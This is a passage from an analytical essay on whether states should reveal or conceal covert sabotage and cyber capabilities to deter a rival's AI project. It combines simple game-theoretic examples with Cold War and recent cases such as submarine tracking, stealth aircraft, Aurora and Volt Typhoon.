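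Even then, proof may not worry the rival enough to deter it. When *r* is 0.4, the rival becomes more worried but still goes ahead, so the state has gained nothing by cutting its real chance of stopping the project from 80 to 32 percent. Proof deters this rival only if *r* is above 0.5.

A state that its rival already fears has less to gain from proving its capability, and doing so may leave it worse off. If the rival initially believes with probability 0.6 that the state has the capability, it perceives a 48 percent chance of sabotage and does not start its project, even without proof. Proving a capability with *r* = 0.4 would lower the perceived chance to 32 percent, and the rival would then start the project.

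Secrecy is bad for both sides in the original example. The rival proceeds because it expects to gain 16 on average. But the state has the capability, so the project has only a 20 percent chance of success and the rival's expected loss is 40. The rival would have stopped if it had known this. The state now has to carry out the sabotage, with a 20 percent chance of failure and some risk that the rival discovers the operation and retaliates. The state might accept this if it only wanted its rival to waste money, but if it fears the project, it would much rather the project had never begun.

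Both the state and its rival would do better if the rival could learn about the flaw, promise not to repair it, and cancel the project. But if *r* is 0.2, a rival that knows about the flaw can break its promise, repair the flaw, and go ahead with an expected gain of 24, whereas it gains nothing by cancelling. The state can foresee this, so it doesn't reveal the flaw.

### What a rival can learn from silence

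A state's silence is also some evidence that it has no capability, because a state with a durable one has a good reason to reveal it. Suppose that 100 states look alike to the rival and that 30 of them have a hidden capability, with *r* equal to 0.7 for 15 of them and 0.2 for the other 15. The 15 states with the durable capabilities, those with an *r* of 0.7, reveal them because this stops the project. Of the 85 states that stay silent, 15 have a capability, so the rival's estimate of the probability that any one of them has it falls from 0.30 to about 0.18.

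This hurts the owners of fragile capabilities. The rival now perceives a 14 percent chance of sabotage by any one of them, down from 24 percent, although their capabilities are as good as before. They still do better to stay silent. Since *r* = 0.2 is now only slightly higher than the rival's belief, proof would raise the perceived chance only to 16 percent, far below the 40 percent needed to stop the project, and would destroy most of the real capability. Because these owners stay silent, the rival's belief doesn't fall all the way to zero.

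China's entry into the Korean War shows how a government can read too much into the absence of visible preparations. In the autumn of 1950 the United States was deciding whether to advance into North Korea and tried to judge whether China would intervene. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) describes how American officials looked for the preparations they would expect from a country about to fight the United States, and did not find them. China had issued warnings, but partly through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. In late November the American command estimated that its 440,000 troops faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers".

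China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea. They marched over mountain roads and hid during the day, and any unit that had to move in daylight had orders to freeze if an aircraft appeared. On 24 November, General Douglas MacArthur began an offensive meant to end the war by Christmas, and a huge Chinese counterattack defeated it. If the Americans had seen the Chinese army, they might have been deterred, but they could also have bombed it before it reached the front.

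Slantchev argues that a strong state may deliberately look weak. In his model, one state makes a demand, and the other can reject it and then buy extra forces before the two fight. These forces are worth their cost only against a strong opponent, so a strong state sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one. It gets less in the negotiations, but has the advantage of surprise if they fail. The same reasoning applies to sabotage if the rival will search its systems thoroughly only when it thinks someone is probably inside them.

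Historians disagree about whether China wanted to deter the Americans. Some think it wanted a fight, and others think its warnings were credible but Washington misjudged them. Slantchev rejects both views. Whatever China intended, American officials treated the lack of visible preparations as much stronger evidence than it was. A government planning an AI project would make the same mistake if it concluded that its rivals had no sabotage capability because none had demonstrated one.

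### Will, reputation and the cost of hardening

The numerical example assumes that a state with the capability will use it. Suppose the rival thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that the state would dare to use it. Even after the state proves its durable capability, the rival sees a 0.6 × 0.56, or about 34 percent, chance of sabotage and proceeds. Proof still raises the rival's estimate only if *r* exceeds *p*, because doubts about will reduce *ps* and *rs* in the same proportion. But these doubts make it harder to reach the level that stops the project. Here *r* would have to be above 0.83, which few sabotage capabilities could achieve.

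The example also involves a single encounter. If two governments deal with each other repeatedly, one that makes false claims may lose its reputation for honesty, and Fearon accepts that this risk can make talk credible when the encounters are frequent and similar enough. But it is harder to catch a government lying about sabotage than about the size of its army. If a government threatens a project and nothing happens, it may have been bluffing, but it may also have tried and failed, or decided that the time wasn't right. The prize in an AI race might also be so large that a government would willingly give up its reputation for one successful bluff.

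Finally, the example treats countermeasures as free, which makes disclosure look worse than it is. A rival that learns of a fragile capability (*r* = 0.2) expects to gain 24 after making its repairs, so a state could safely reveal even this capability if the repairs cost more than 24. They might cost that much if the rival had to replace a compromised component in every server in a data centre, but clearly not if one engineer could patch the flaw in an afternoon.

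### Threats to harm something else

Deterrence by punishment can avoid some of these difficulties, because the threatened harm can fall on something other than the project. In the example, a rival that expects no sabotage would gain 40 from its project. It would give up if it saw a 50 percent chance of losing 100 elsewhere, perhaps through trade sanctions or an attack on a naval base. Repairing its AI systems would not reduce that loss. A state could even disclose a flaw in the project to show how skilled its hackers are, and then threaten an unrelated target.

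The threat is still hard to prove if the punishment is a cyberattack. To convince a rival that it can black out the rival's cities, a state may have to reveal something about how it got into the power grid, and the rival can then close that route. *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (Libicki, 2013) also notes that cyberattack capabilities are hard to demonstrate. But threatening a whole country leaves more possible targets than threatening a single project, so the rival will find it harder to protect them all.

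A state can also rely on forces that everyone can see. Gartzke and Lindsay interpret American policy this way. The United States promises to answer cyberattacks at a time and place of its choosing, with whatever means it thinks appropriate, so its armed forces help make the threat credible. Libicki (2018) describes how a hidden cyber capability can support such a threat. Suppose a government considering an attack expects its air defences to stop American bombers, but its own computer specialists warn that the United States may be able to disable those defences. Because the bombers are already a credible threat, the United States only needs the government to be unsure that its defences will work. It doesn't have to prove that it has a particular exploit.

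A state that threatens punishment usually gives up some of the advantages of covert sabotage. The rival has to connect the harm with its decision to continue the project, so the state can't easily stay anonymous, and the rival will know whom to retaliate against. The state's threat to start a trade war or bomb a base may then be hard to believe for the traditional reason that carrying it out would do the state itself so much harm.

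Cyber threats may also be weak for reasons other than doubts about capability. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on Tantalus, a wargame that 1,090 people played across 394 games. Players chose an action, heard any threats from other players, and could then change their minds, so the researchers could see directly when a threat had worked. Threats of cyberattack changed players' minds less often than nuclear threats did. Booth and Reddie attribute this to how players perceived the two kinds of threat, not to doubts about whether the other side could carry them out. Players in a game have much less to lose than governments do, and nuclear threats are a demanding comparison. But if governments react similarly, a state could prove its cyber capability and its rival might still take the risk.

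## When do states choose to reveal a secret capability?

Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states competing through many years of peace can sometimes gain more than they lose by revealing a capability that depends on secrecy. Most scholars who study military secrecy have assumed that a government will hide any such capability.

In International Security's podcast interview *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Austin Long explains a theory of when states reveal such capabilities. States are more willing to reveal a capability if they have other ways of doing the same job, because losing it then matters less, or if the rival would struggle to counter it. A software company can often write and distribute a patch quickly, but a navy may need years to redesign its ships.

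| | Rival would be slow to counter it | Rival could counter it quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **State has alternatives** | Reveal (intercepts of Soviet air defence, 1983) | Depends on the details |
| **State has no alternative** | Depends on the details | Conceal (tracking of Soviet submarines in the 1960s, CANOPY WING) |

Long says a state can reveal a capability "all day long" if it is replaceable and hard to counter, but will guard most closely one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter. The theory makes no firm prediction about capabilities that are replaceable but easy to counter, or irreplaceable but hard to counter. Long also accepts that other conditions probably matter.

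The rival's ability to respond largely determines *r*, the share of a capability's effect that survives disclosure. In the earlier worked example of an AI project, disclosure deterred the rival only if *r* was above 0.5.

A replacement doesn't change that threshold, but it reduces what the state loses if deterrence fails. With *r* at 0.4, disclosing its only capability cuts the state's real chance of stopping the project from 80 to 32 percent. If the state also has an equally good second capability that is still secret, the chance falls only from 96 to about 86 percent. The rival proceeds either way, unless it suspects that the second capability exists. A state therefore loses little by revealing a capability that is replaceable but fragile, though doing so may not deter the rival.

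The decision to reveal also depends on timing. In a major war, Long expects states to use their secret capabilities. In a crisis, a state could reveal a capability to make its rival back down, but the rival could then repair its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. Green and Long see more value in peacetime disclosure, which can influence what the rival builds. A government that has spent a decade building the wrong fleet can't easily recover the money or time.

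### Tracking Soviet missile submarines

Their main evidence is the submarine case described earlier. In the 1960s Soviet ballistic missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to cross much of the Atlantic to threaten American cities. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2014), an earlier article by Long and Green, describes how the US Navy found them. Temperature and pressure at a certain depth bend sound waves so that they travel hundreds of miles with little loss, and a network of underwater microphones picked up the submarines' noise. Aircraft and quieter American submarines then closed in, and sometimes followed a Soviet submarine for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were following.

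According to Long, the Americans believed this capability met both conditions for secrecy. It gave them warning of Soviet preparations for war that they could hardly get any other way, and they expected the Soviets to fix the weakness fairly easily once they knew about it. After the spy ring of John Walker and others in the US Navy gave the secret away, the Soviets developed longer-range missiles and began keeping their missile submarines in defended waters near home.

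This was a major response, but Long himself calls it hugely expensive and slow. American officials had apparently underestimated how hard the weakness would be to fix. This is compatible with the theory, because a government has to act on its forecast of the rival's response. But a state that underestimates the difficulty of a fix will hide capabilities it could safely have revealed. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains the Soviet change partly differently, arguing that the Soviet navy had long preferred to stay on the defensive and that better missiles let it do so. Walker's information may therefore have had less influence than the timing suggests.

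By the 1980s the Americans had recovered much of their ability to find Soviet submarines. Their new equipment included ships that towed long strings of microphones, and they had allegedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. This time American admirals talked about the capability in public, including before Congress. Long says they had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines, however much they learned. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American military and industrial strength and convince them that they could not match it.

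The change between the two periods may have been less sharp than this account implies. Perse (1986) notes in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security 1970 to 1985* that American officials had often said the Soviets expected Western forces to attack their missile submarines. This let officials mention the threat without describing any American capability.

Long considers the 1980s disclosures fairly effective, but the evidence is mixed. The foreword to Cote's history of antisubmarine warfare dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s. If that is right, the Soviets were fixing their submarines' noise problem while the Americans were still publicizing it. One expert interviewed for CIMSEC's *1980s Maritime Strategy Series* knew of no deep study of Soviet archives that would show whether the threat to the submarines helped to deter a war. The same expert had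 feared that the threat would make escalation more likely.

The Soviets may have taken the admirals' public claims seriously because Walker's spy ring, active until 1985, let them compare those claims with stolen American secrets for several years. A state that protects its secrets better would have more trouble getting its rival to believe it.

### CANOPY WING and Flight 007

An alleged American programme called CANOPY WING fits the theory well, but the evidence for it is thin. Green and Long, who rely on East German intelligence sources, say the United States developed it in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The capability would have been extremely valuable in a war, and the Soviets could probably have countered it fairly easily, so the Americans kept it secret. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* describes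 what seems to be the same effort. It cites a source who claims the Americans had found a way to stop the Soviet high command from sending orders to its missiles, submarines and aircraft, and says the Soviets apparently fixed the weakness later.

The motive Green and Long suggest is plausible, but a government that says nothing leaves little evidence of its reasons. If the East German sources are accurate, the other side had learned the secret anyway.

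After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner, in September 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that the Soviet government was lying about the attack. Green and Long suggest that it could risk revealing that it listened to low-level voice traffic because this capability was useful but hardly unique. New procedures and encryption would also have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defence forces were powerful, rigid and likely to resist such changes.

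Green and Long say only that this may have been the reasoning. The administration had an unusually good opportunity to embarrass its rival, and might have released the intercepts even if that seriously harmed American intelligence. It also wasn't trying to deter anything. The case shows that a government will sometimes risk a secret source for political gain, but it is weak evidence about whether a threat based on one would work.

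### Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials make them hard to detect by radar, kept most of their value after the Soviets learned about them. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) traces how the secret came out. The magazine *Aviation Week* reported on the research in 1975, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced the technology in August 1980. But the Pentagon hid the F-117 attack aircraft until November 1988, five years after it entered service, and put the B-2 bomber on public display twelve days after revealing the F-117.

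The Americans had good reason to expect a slow Soviet response. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. In 1985 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. This fits Green and Long's theory, but Mahnken's account suggests that domestic politics influenced the timing at least as much. Brown made his announcement during an election campaign, partly to answer criticism of President Jimmy Carter for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The programme's budget would also soon be too large to hide. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter of playing politics with stealth, waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117.

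The United States also allegedly misled the Soviets about how stealth worked. Green and Long think it mixed false information with enough truth to convince the Soviets that the threat was real without helping them counter it. Deception is only one way to signal a secret capability, and the evidence for it here is weak. Most of it comes from one of the campaign's chief architects, who cites unclassified sources and has an obvious interest in calling it a success. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system designed to counter stealth. The deception may have contributed to this, but such a system may also have been too difficult to build.

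The F-117 performed very well in the 1991 Gulf War, more than two years after its unveiling. Serbian forces shot one down in 1999, which Mahnken attributes to luck, clever low-technology tactics and poor American planning. Mahnken also reports that the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8 percent a year after the F-117 entered service. But the aircraft was officially secret for the first five of those years, so its unveiling may explain little of the increase. The higher spending shows that the Soviets wanted to stop American bombers, but not whether they were any less willing to risk a war.

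### How governments decide

In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, summed up Pentagon policy as "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." This doesn't specify which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal. Mahnken suggests that a government should consider how much the rival cares about the capability, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, how quickly the rival could find a countermeasure, how much that would cost, and how soon the government could field something new itself. These criteria largely overlap with Green and Long's two conditions, but place more emphasis on the rival's internal politics. That seems sensible given the role that Soviet bureaucracy may have played in the Flight 007 decision.

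Mahnken wants disclosures to make rivals waste money as well as deter them, so an expensive and useless countermeasure would count as a success. He therefore suggests that the United States could reveal obsolete projects or hint at capabilities that don't exist.

American officials planned to fake hits in a series of missile defence tests in 1983 and 1984. If an interceptor got close enough to its target, they would blow the target up. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth test, officials removed the explosive but made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it. They later dropped the deception, partly because Soviet leaders might discover it and lose respect for American technology. Mahnken does not assess the accuracy of the public sources he uses, so some details may be wrong. But any government that knows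 about such tricks has a good reason to distrust a rival's demonstrations, including honest ones.

Governments also keep secrets for reasons that have little to do with strategy. The Soviet Union built a version of the Doomsday Machine, called Perimetr, and did not disclose it for some time. Mahnken points out that classification rules and bureaucratic habits sometimes determine what a government reveals. Under American secrecy rules, very few officials know about all of the country's secret programmes, and an official who doesn't know what else is in the arsenal can hardly judge whether a capability is replaceable. Green and Long quote an American wargamer who complained that secret capabilities appear in exercises as "magic pixie dust", which players must take on trust.

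### Copying, practice and partial disclosure

*Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange that includes Green and Long, debates the risk that disclosure will help the technology spread. The theory's two conditions don't directly cover this risk. A capability could look suitable for disclosure because it is replaceable and hard to counter, but still be easy to copy. The state might then deter its rival this year and face the same capability in the hands of that rival, or of other states, a few years later.

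The risk that a rival will copy a revealed capability depends on what the rival learns. The Soviets had known about American stealth research since 1975, but in 1984 the CIA thought they were unlikely to deploy stealth aircraft before the 1990s. Knowing that such an aircraft was possible hadn't given them the ability to build one. Similarly, a general claim to have a software exploit gives a rival little to work with, but the exploit is much easier to copy if the rival obtains the code.

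Holmes, a naval strategist, objects that states rarely have to choose between revealing everything and concealing everything. A navy can convince a rival that it can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret. This approach helps less with sabotage, where evidence of what an attack can do may show the target where to look for the weakness. Holmes also warns that forces can't practise properly with a weapon kept completely secret. Mahnken gives the example of the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun that France developed in great secrecy in the 1860s. French soldiers had few chances to work out how best to use it, and it had very little effect on the Franco-Prussian War. A saboteur who never tests an attack faces a similar risk.

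Observers can also overestimate or underestimate a capability. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who observed that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their weapons and antennae on deck, while superior American ships hid their missiles inside the hull. The less capable Soviet fleet may therefore have impressed observers more. Holmes also criticises Green and Long for saying little about what their Cold War case means for today's governments.

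### Revealing a capability in a crisis

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu are more optimistic than Green and Long about revealing secret capabilities in a crisis. Their report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses a formal model of bargaining. They chose this method partly because states hide or exaggerate their strength, so the available historical cases may be unrepresentative. The model has an aggressor and a defender. Neither fully knows the other's strength or intentions, and each sees the other's gain as its own loss. No human players take part, and the report gives its conclusions in words, without equations or numerical results.

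Jensen and colleagues identify three situations in which revealing a capability makes sense. A state can reveal a new capability instead of applying direct military pressure when it is much stronger than its rival realises. When two states are similar in strength, the defender can reveal one to make a reckless opponent reconsider. A state can also reveal a new capability to compensate for poor performance in another war, as Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to do after its setbacks in Ukraine. In each case the rival has to notice the disclosure and revise its estimate of the military balance.

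Mahnken doubts that unveiling a new capability during a crisis would override the political pressures behind the crisis. Jensen and colleagues recognise that disclosure may help a rival develop countermeasures, but the conditions they give for their three situations don't include how long those countermeasures would take. Their advice therefore suits revealing a new missile better than revealing a flaw that the rival could patch before the crisis ended. They also give no numerical results, so readers can't tell how large an advantage the state would need or how much of the capability would have to survive.

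The strength of Long's objection that revealing a capability in a crisis may gain a state only two years also depends on what the state wants. Two years might be too little to justify the disclosure in a territorial dispute that could last for generations, but could be very valuable to a state trying to reach a technological milestone before its rival.

### From submarines to software

In the Cold War cases where the United States revealed a capability, the Soviets couldn't counter it just by knowing about it. They had to build quieter submarines, find a way to detect stealth aircraft, or reform a military organisation that resisted change. CANOPY WING, which exploited weaknesses in communications, is probably the closest case to modern hacking. The United States allegedly hid it, and the Soviets apparently fixed the weaknesses. Mahnken notes that states have guarded code-breaking and electronic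 warfare techniques especially closely because rivals can counter them quickly. The Cold War record therefore gives little reason to expect governments to reveal their best cyber capabilities.

Long similarly contrasts patching software with "bending metal", but accepts that cyber capabilities differ from one another. He told International Security that a way into a network with no outside connection might be harder to replace than most cyber capabilities and easier for the target to close off. If so, the theory would favour keeping it secret.

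Ordinary exploits are harder to classify. A well-funded state can often replace them, as Ablon and Bogart found, so it may lose little by revealing one. But if the target promptly installs a patch, *r* will be close to zero and the exploit will deter nobody. It would mainly serve as evidence of what else the state might have. A foothold inside a closely guarded project could be just as fragile and much harder to replace, so revealing it would be a far greater loss.

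Some software weaknesses, such as those in old industrial control systems, are more like noisy submarines. But a state must know a lot about its rival to rely on such a weakness. The Americans had agents such as Tolkachev, but Mahnken writes that they still needed decades to understand Soviet decision-making well. In 2020 he saw no comparable American effort to understand China.

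## How can a state show what it can do without showing how?

A flaw won't deter a rival that can quickly patch it. A state that reveals such a flaw hopes the rival will draw conclusions about what the state has kept back. The same is true of a state that boasts, leaks information or lets the rival find an intrusion. The rival has to judge what else the state can do and whether it would dare to do it.

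### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to send signals costly enough to believe. They can sink costs by paying in advance for something, such as mobilising troops, and that money is gone whatever the rival does next. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they face only if they fail to carry out a threat. For example, a president who promises on television to defend an ally and then backs down will look weak to voters. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost.

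In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon recognised that real leaders sometimes bluff, and left this as a puzzle.

Burning an exploit is a sunk cost, because the state can't recover the time, money and intelligence work it spent on the exploit, whether or not the rival gives in. But Fearon's model is about how much a state cares, not what it can do. Burning an exploit also shrinks the arsenal the state is threatening to use, whereas mobilised troops can still fight if the rival ignores them.

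Leaders can make some threats credible by tying their hands, which means making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. This is difficult with covert sabotage, because voters can't easily tell whether a leader who promised to stop a rival's AI project has tried. They may find out only if the project plainly succeeds, and by then punishing the leader would be too late to help.

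### Burning one exploit to hint at others

*Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) proposes that a state privately send its rival's leaders a demand, along with details of a flaw the rival hadn't found. The message might identify the faulty code or a logic bomb, which is destructive code already planted and waiting for a trigger. The state doesn't attack anything, and the rival can fix the flaw at once. The threat comes from any other flaws or planted code the state hasn't revealed.

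Neuman and Poznansky think the rival would learn how sophisticated the sender is, and that the sender cares enough to give up months of work. The choice of flaw could also indicate the stakes, since giving up a way to cut off a region's power and water is a bigger sacrifice than giving up a way to block a database. A private message also lets the rival give in without public humiliation.

They also argue that the rival can be reasonably sure the remaining exploits are at least as damaging as the one revealed. This seems too strong, because a state with one excellent exploit and several poor ones would have good reason to reveal the excellent one.

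Burning an exploit shows that a state has others only if a state with no others would have kept it. Suppose that stopping a rival's project is worth 100 to a state, that each exploit would stop it with probability 0.8, and that exploits fail independently. Without a signal, the rival will go ahead. A state with one exploit can expect 80 by keeping it for sabotage, while a state with three can expect 99.2. If burning an exploit deters the rival with probability *q*, the first state can expect 100*q* from burning its only one, and the second can expect 96 + 4*q* from burning one of its three. Both should burn an exploit only if *q* is above 0.8. The state with three loses less by burning one, but it also gains less from deterrence, and the two effects cancel out. The rival therefore learns that the state had an exploit, but nothing about whether it has more.

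This changes if sabotage brings a loss of its own, such as from the risk of retaliation. If that loss is 5, the state with one exploit should burn it only if *q* is above 0.75, but the state with three should burn one if *q* is above about 0.36. If half of all governments would ignore any signal, *q* can't exceed 0.5. The signal is most informative when it is fairly likely to fail, as it is here, because only the state with three would burn an exploit, and a rival that saw one burned could correctly infer that there were more.

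Neuman and Poznansky accept that revealing one exploit may expose related ones, a danger the RAND study also described. But they hope that tools made for a single target will limit the damage, and they quote the former CIA director Michael Hayden, who said that hackers often have to make such tools by hand.

The rival may also mistake the sender's intent. Neuman and Poznansky suggest that a state could disclose a flaw without a threat as a gesture of goodwill, so a rival that receives the details of a flaw along with a vague warning might wonder whether it is being threatened. They also doubt that cyber threats can win large concessions, since the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a power cut. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power would presumably be just as unwilling to make such concessions.

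### Breaking your own generator

A state can show what an attack would do by carrying it out on its own equipment. In the Aurora test of March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, attacked a large diesel generator by remotely opening and closing its circuit breakers out of step with the electricity grid. The generator shook, smoked and broke down. CNN broadcast a video of the test that September.

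Aurora is a poor test of deterrence because its purpose was to study a danger to American power companies. But a foreign government that watched the video would have learned that a computer attack could physically destroy a generator. The video didn't show whether the Americans could get into that government's grid, because the engineers in Idaho already controlled the generator they were attacking.

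A demonstration at home doesn't show that a state can break into a particular target, which is usually the hardest part of a sabotage capability to prove. Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, points out that a state with a conventional weapon can use it against anyone in range, while a state that can carry out cyberattacks in general may be unable to attack a particular target. Even the state itself can't be sure that it can until its hackers have got in.

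A demonstration can also help others defend against the attack. The Aurora video showed power companies around the world what kind of attack to guard against. A state that filmed itself wrecking the cooling system of its own AI data centre would similarly help its rival decide what to protect. That help matters less if the weakness is in the physical design and takes years to remove.

### Loud weapons and calling cards

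Ordinary cyberweapons hide both the attack and the attacker. *Overcoming the Cyber Weapons Paradox* (Goines 2017) discusses a request by the head of US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking organisation, for "loud" weapons that the victim could easily find and trace to the United States. A loud attack would show which assets the United States was prepared to defend. It would also let others experience a capability they had only suspected.

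The first benefit is mostly useful for punishment and matters less for MAIM, which doesn't depend on anyone identifying the attacker. But a loud attack could also help a saboteur by making clear that there had been an attack, since quieter sabotage might pass for bad luck, as it may have done in North Korea.

Goines, a military lawyer, worries mainly that using a weapon openly sacrifices it and may also ruin an intelligence agency's operation that relies on the same flaw. As he understood the American process in 2017, military planners proposed an operation and a senior official approved it, probably without knowing every flaw the other agencies were using. He recommends that the agencies jointly decide which weapons to sacrifice. That would help prevent accidental losses, but a weapon chosen because the agencies can spare it is weaker evidence of what the state could do in a serious attack.

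A less violent option is to break in and leave evidence. In *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, quoted by Harris (2013), Libicki says the most obvious demonstration is to hack the enemy's system, "leave a calling card", and hope that somebody passes it on to national leaders. That last step could easily fail, because a technician who finds the intrusion may simply remove the malware, or may not want to tell a minister that someone got in.

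Repeated intrusions are much stronger evidence than a single one. Libicki suggests that after several similar intrusions, a target may conclude that the attacker can return whenever it likes. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state's hackers are highly skilled. Skilled hackers would get in on 80 percent of attempts, and ordinary ones on 20 percent. One successful intrusion raises the rival's estimate to 63 percent, and three in a row raise it to 96 percent.

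This calculation assumes that the rival knows about failed attempts. If it notices only the successes, it may overestimate an ordinary hacking team that got in ten times out of fifty. The calculation also assumes that the rival fully removes the intruders each time. Otherwise, three discoveries may be evidence of one old foothold.

Even repeated intrusions show only that the state can get into a system. Libicki stresses that making the system fail is harder, because the attacker must understand what would break it and keep its operators from quickly repairing the damage. A frightened target may not appreciate the difference, which helps the state making the threat, but a confident one may decide that it could disconnect its systems in a war or that nobody could seriously harm them.

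### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting

The Chinese hacking campaign that Western researchers call Volt Typhoon may have served as a signal of what China could do, but it probably didn't begin as one. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers were preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis, and had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The intruders relied heavily on tools already installed on their victims' machines, which made them hard to detect, and hackers who want to be found don't usually try this hard to hide.

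In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December had acknowledged China's role in years of intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports, and had linked them to growing American support for Taiwan. The newspaper called the key remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", as quoted in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* by the security expert Schneier, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. According to SecurityWeek, American officials concluded that China wanted to scare the United States away from getting involved.

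The Americans were startled because Chinese officials had previously blamed a criminal group, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. Dakota Cary, an analyst at the security company SentinelOne, said a Chinese official would probably admit such a thing only on instructions from the top of the government (WLS-AM, 2025). If Cary is right, the meeting was a deliberate signal, whatever the purpose of the original intrusions. China gave up some deniability by sending it, but no access that was still secret, because the Americans had already found the footholds.

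The Americans presumably learned more about China's intentions than about its capability. They already knew that Chinese hackers had been inside the networks, but still couldn't know how many footholds were left or how much damage the hackers could do with them.

There is little sign that the threat changed American policy on Taiwan. In December 2025, a year after the meeting, the United States announced arms sales to Taiwan worth more than $10 billion. But China may have been trying to influence whether the United States would fight for Taiwan in a war, and the threat could still work for that purpose. The discovery also led American agencies to tell infrastructure companies how to search for intruders, which may have reduced China's ability to carry out the threat.

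The U.S. response did little to deter America's adversaries. According to a commentary in The Cipher Brief (2026), China and Russia have repeatedly targeted American infrastructure without a meaningful response. The United States may have responded secretly, but that would do little to deter anyone who didn't know about it.

### Can governments read each other's secret signals?

The Geneva remarks raise the question of whether a rival will recognise and believe a private or deniable signal. Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) argue in *Covert Communication* that it often will. They used declassified records to study covert Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War. Rival governments noticed these interventions and treated them as evidence of resolve, even though they were meant to be hidden from the public.

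Carson and Yarhi-Milo give several reasons covert aid was believable. The sponsor spent resources it could not recover and risked escalation by the other side. The leader also took a political risk at home, because the operation might be exposed.

O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, finds the study persuasive but notes that open intervention usually costs more and carries greater risks, so a rival might conclude that a government acting covertly doesn't care enough to act openly. O'Rourke counted 66 covert and only 6 overt American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. In many of the covert cases, American leaders thought an invasion was more likely to succeed but the stakes were too low to justify one.

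Carson and Yarhi-Milo anticipate this objection. They argue that a rival that knows open intervention is impractical will compare covert action with doing nothing, rather than with open intervention, and will therefore see it as bold. This is plausible for conflicts where open intervention risked nuclear war, but less convincing for countries such as Guatemala, where the United States could have invaded.

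O'Rourke also asks how a rival can tell that a covert operation is a signal, since governments have many other reasons for secrecy. A state could explain its intent in a private message, as Neuman and Poznansky recommend, but this makes denial harder.

The cases from Angola and Afghanistan offer some evidence that a state can show its will without a public threat. They are much weaker evidence about fragile capabilities, which depend on secrecy, because a rifle still works after the enemy learns who supplied it.

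### The leaks about Russia's power grid

In June 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling computer code inside Russia's electricity grid. The newspaper relied on three months of interviews with current and former officials. According to Bloomberg's *U.S. Ramps Up Online Attacks on Russian Power Grid, NYT Says*, the United States had probed the grid since at least 2012 but had recently become much more aggressive, partly as a warning to President Vladimir Putin. There was no evidence that the United States had turned off any power.

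No official confirmed the operation on the record. President Donald Trump called the report "a virtual act of Treason" and said it was untrue. But GZERO Media (2019) thought the leak was probably intentional, and some evidence supports this. National Security Council officials told the *Times* that they had no security concerns about the details. National security adviser John Bolton had also said publicly that week that countries conducting cyber operations against the United States would face consequences.

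GZERO Media compared the operation to mining a harbour. Both pose a threat, but malicious code can be easier to disable than mines once the target knows about it. A navy still has to find and clear the mines, which is slow and dangerous, whereas a power company may be able to remove the code or switch to manual controls. After the report, Russia's engineers could at least start looking for the code, but the report didn't describe it, so the United States may have lost little.

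The leak also gave Russia a reason to doubt American will. Truthdig's *Trump Calls Newspaper Report on Russia Power Grid 'Treason'* reports that two officials told the *Times* they believed Trump hadn't received a detailed briefing, because others feared he might cancel the operation or tell foreign officials about it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NYT* describes a classified order that let the military act without his approval. A Russian reader might therefore have believed the code existed but doubted that the president would allow its use.

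Russia showed no obvious restraint after the leak. By the spring of 2020, its intelligence service was inside several American government departments through a tampered update from the software company SolarWinds. That was espionage, so it doesn't prove that the warning failed to deter an attack on the American grid. But Russia had never blacked out an American city before the leak, so the absence of a blackout since then is only weak evidence that the leak worked.

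Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops*, published in January 2020, interprets leaks about cyber operations as costly signals, because cyber tools are scarce and publicity makes them harder to reuse. Anonymous sources also let the administration keep its options open. The article contrasts these leaks with more open statements about plans to target Russian leaders if Russia interfered in the 2020 election, which limited the administration's options by leading the public to expect a response.

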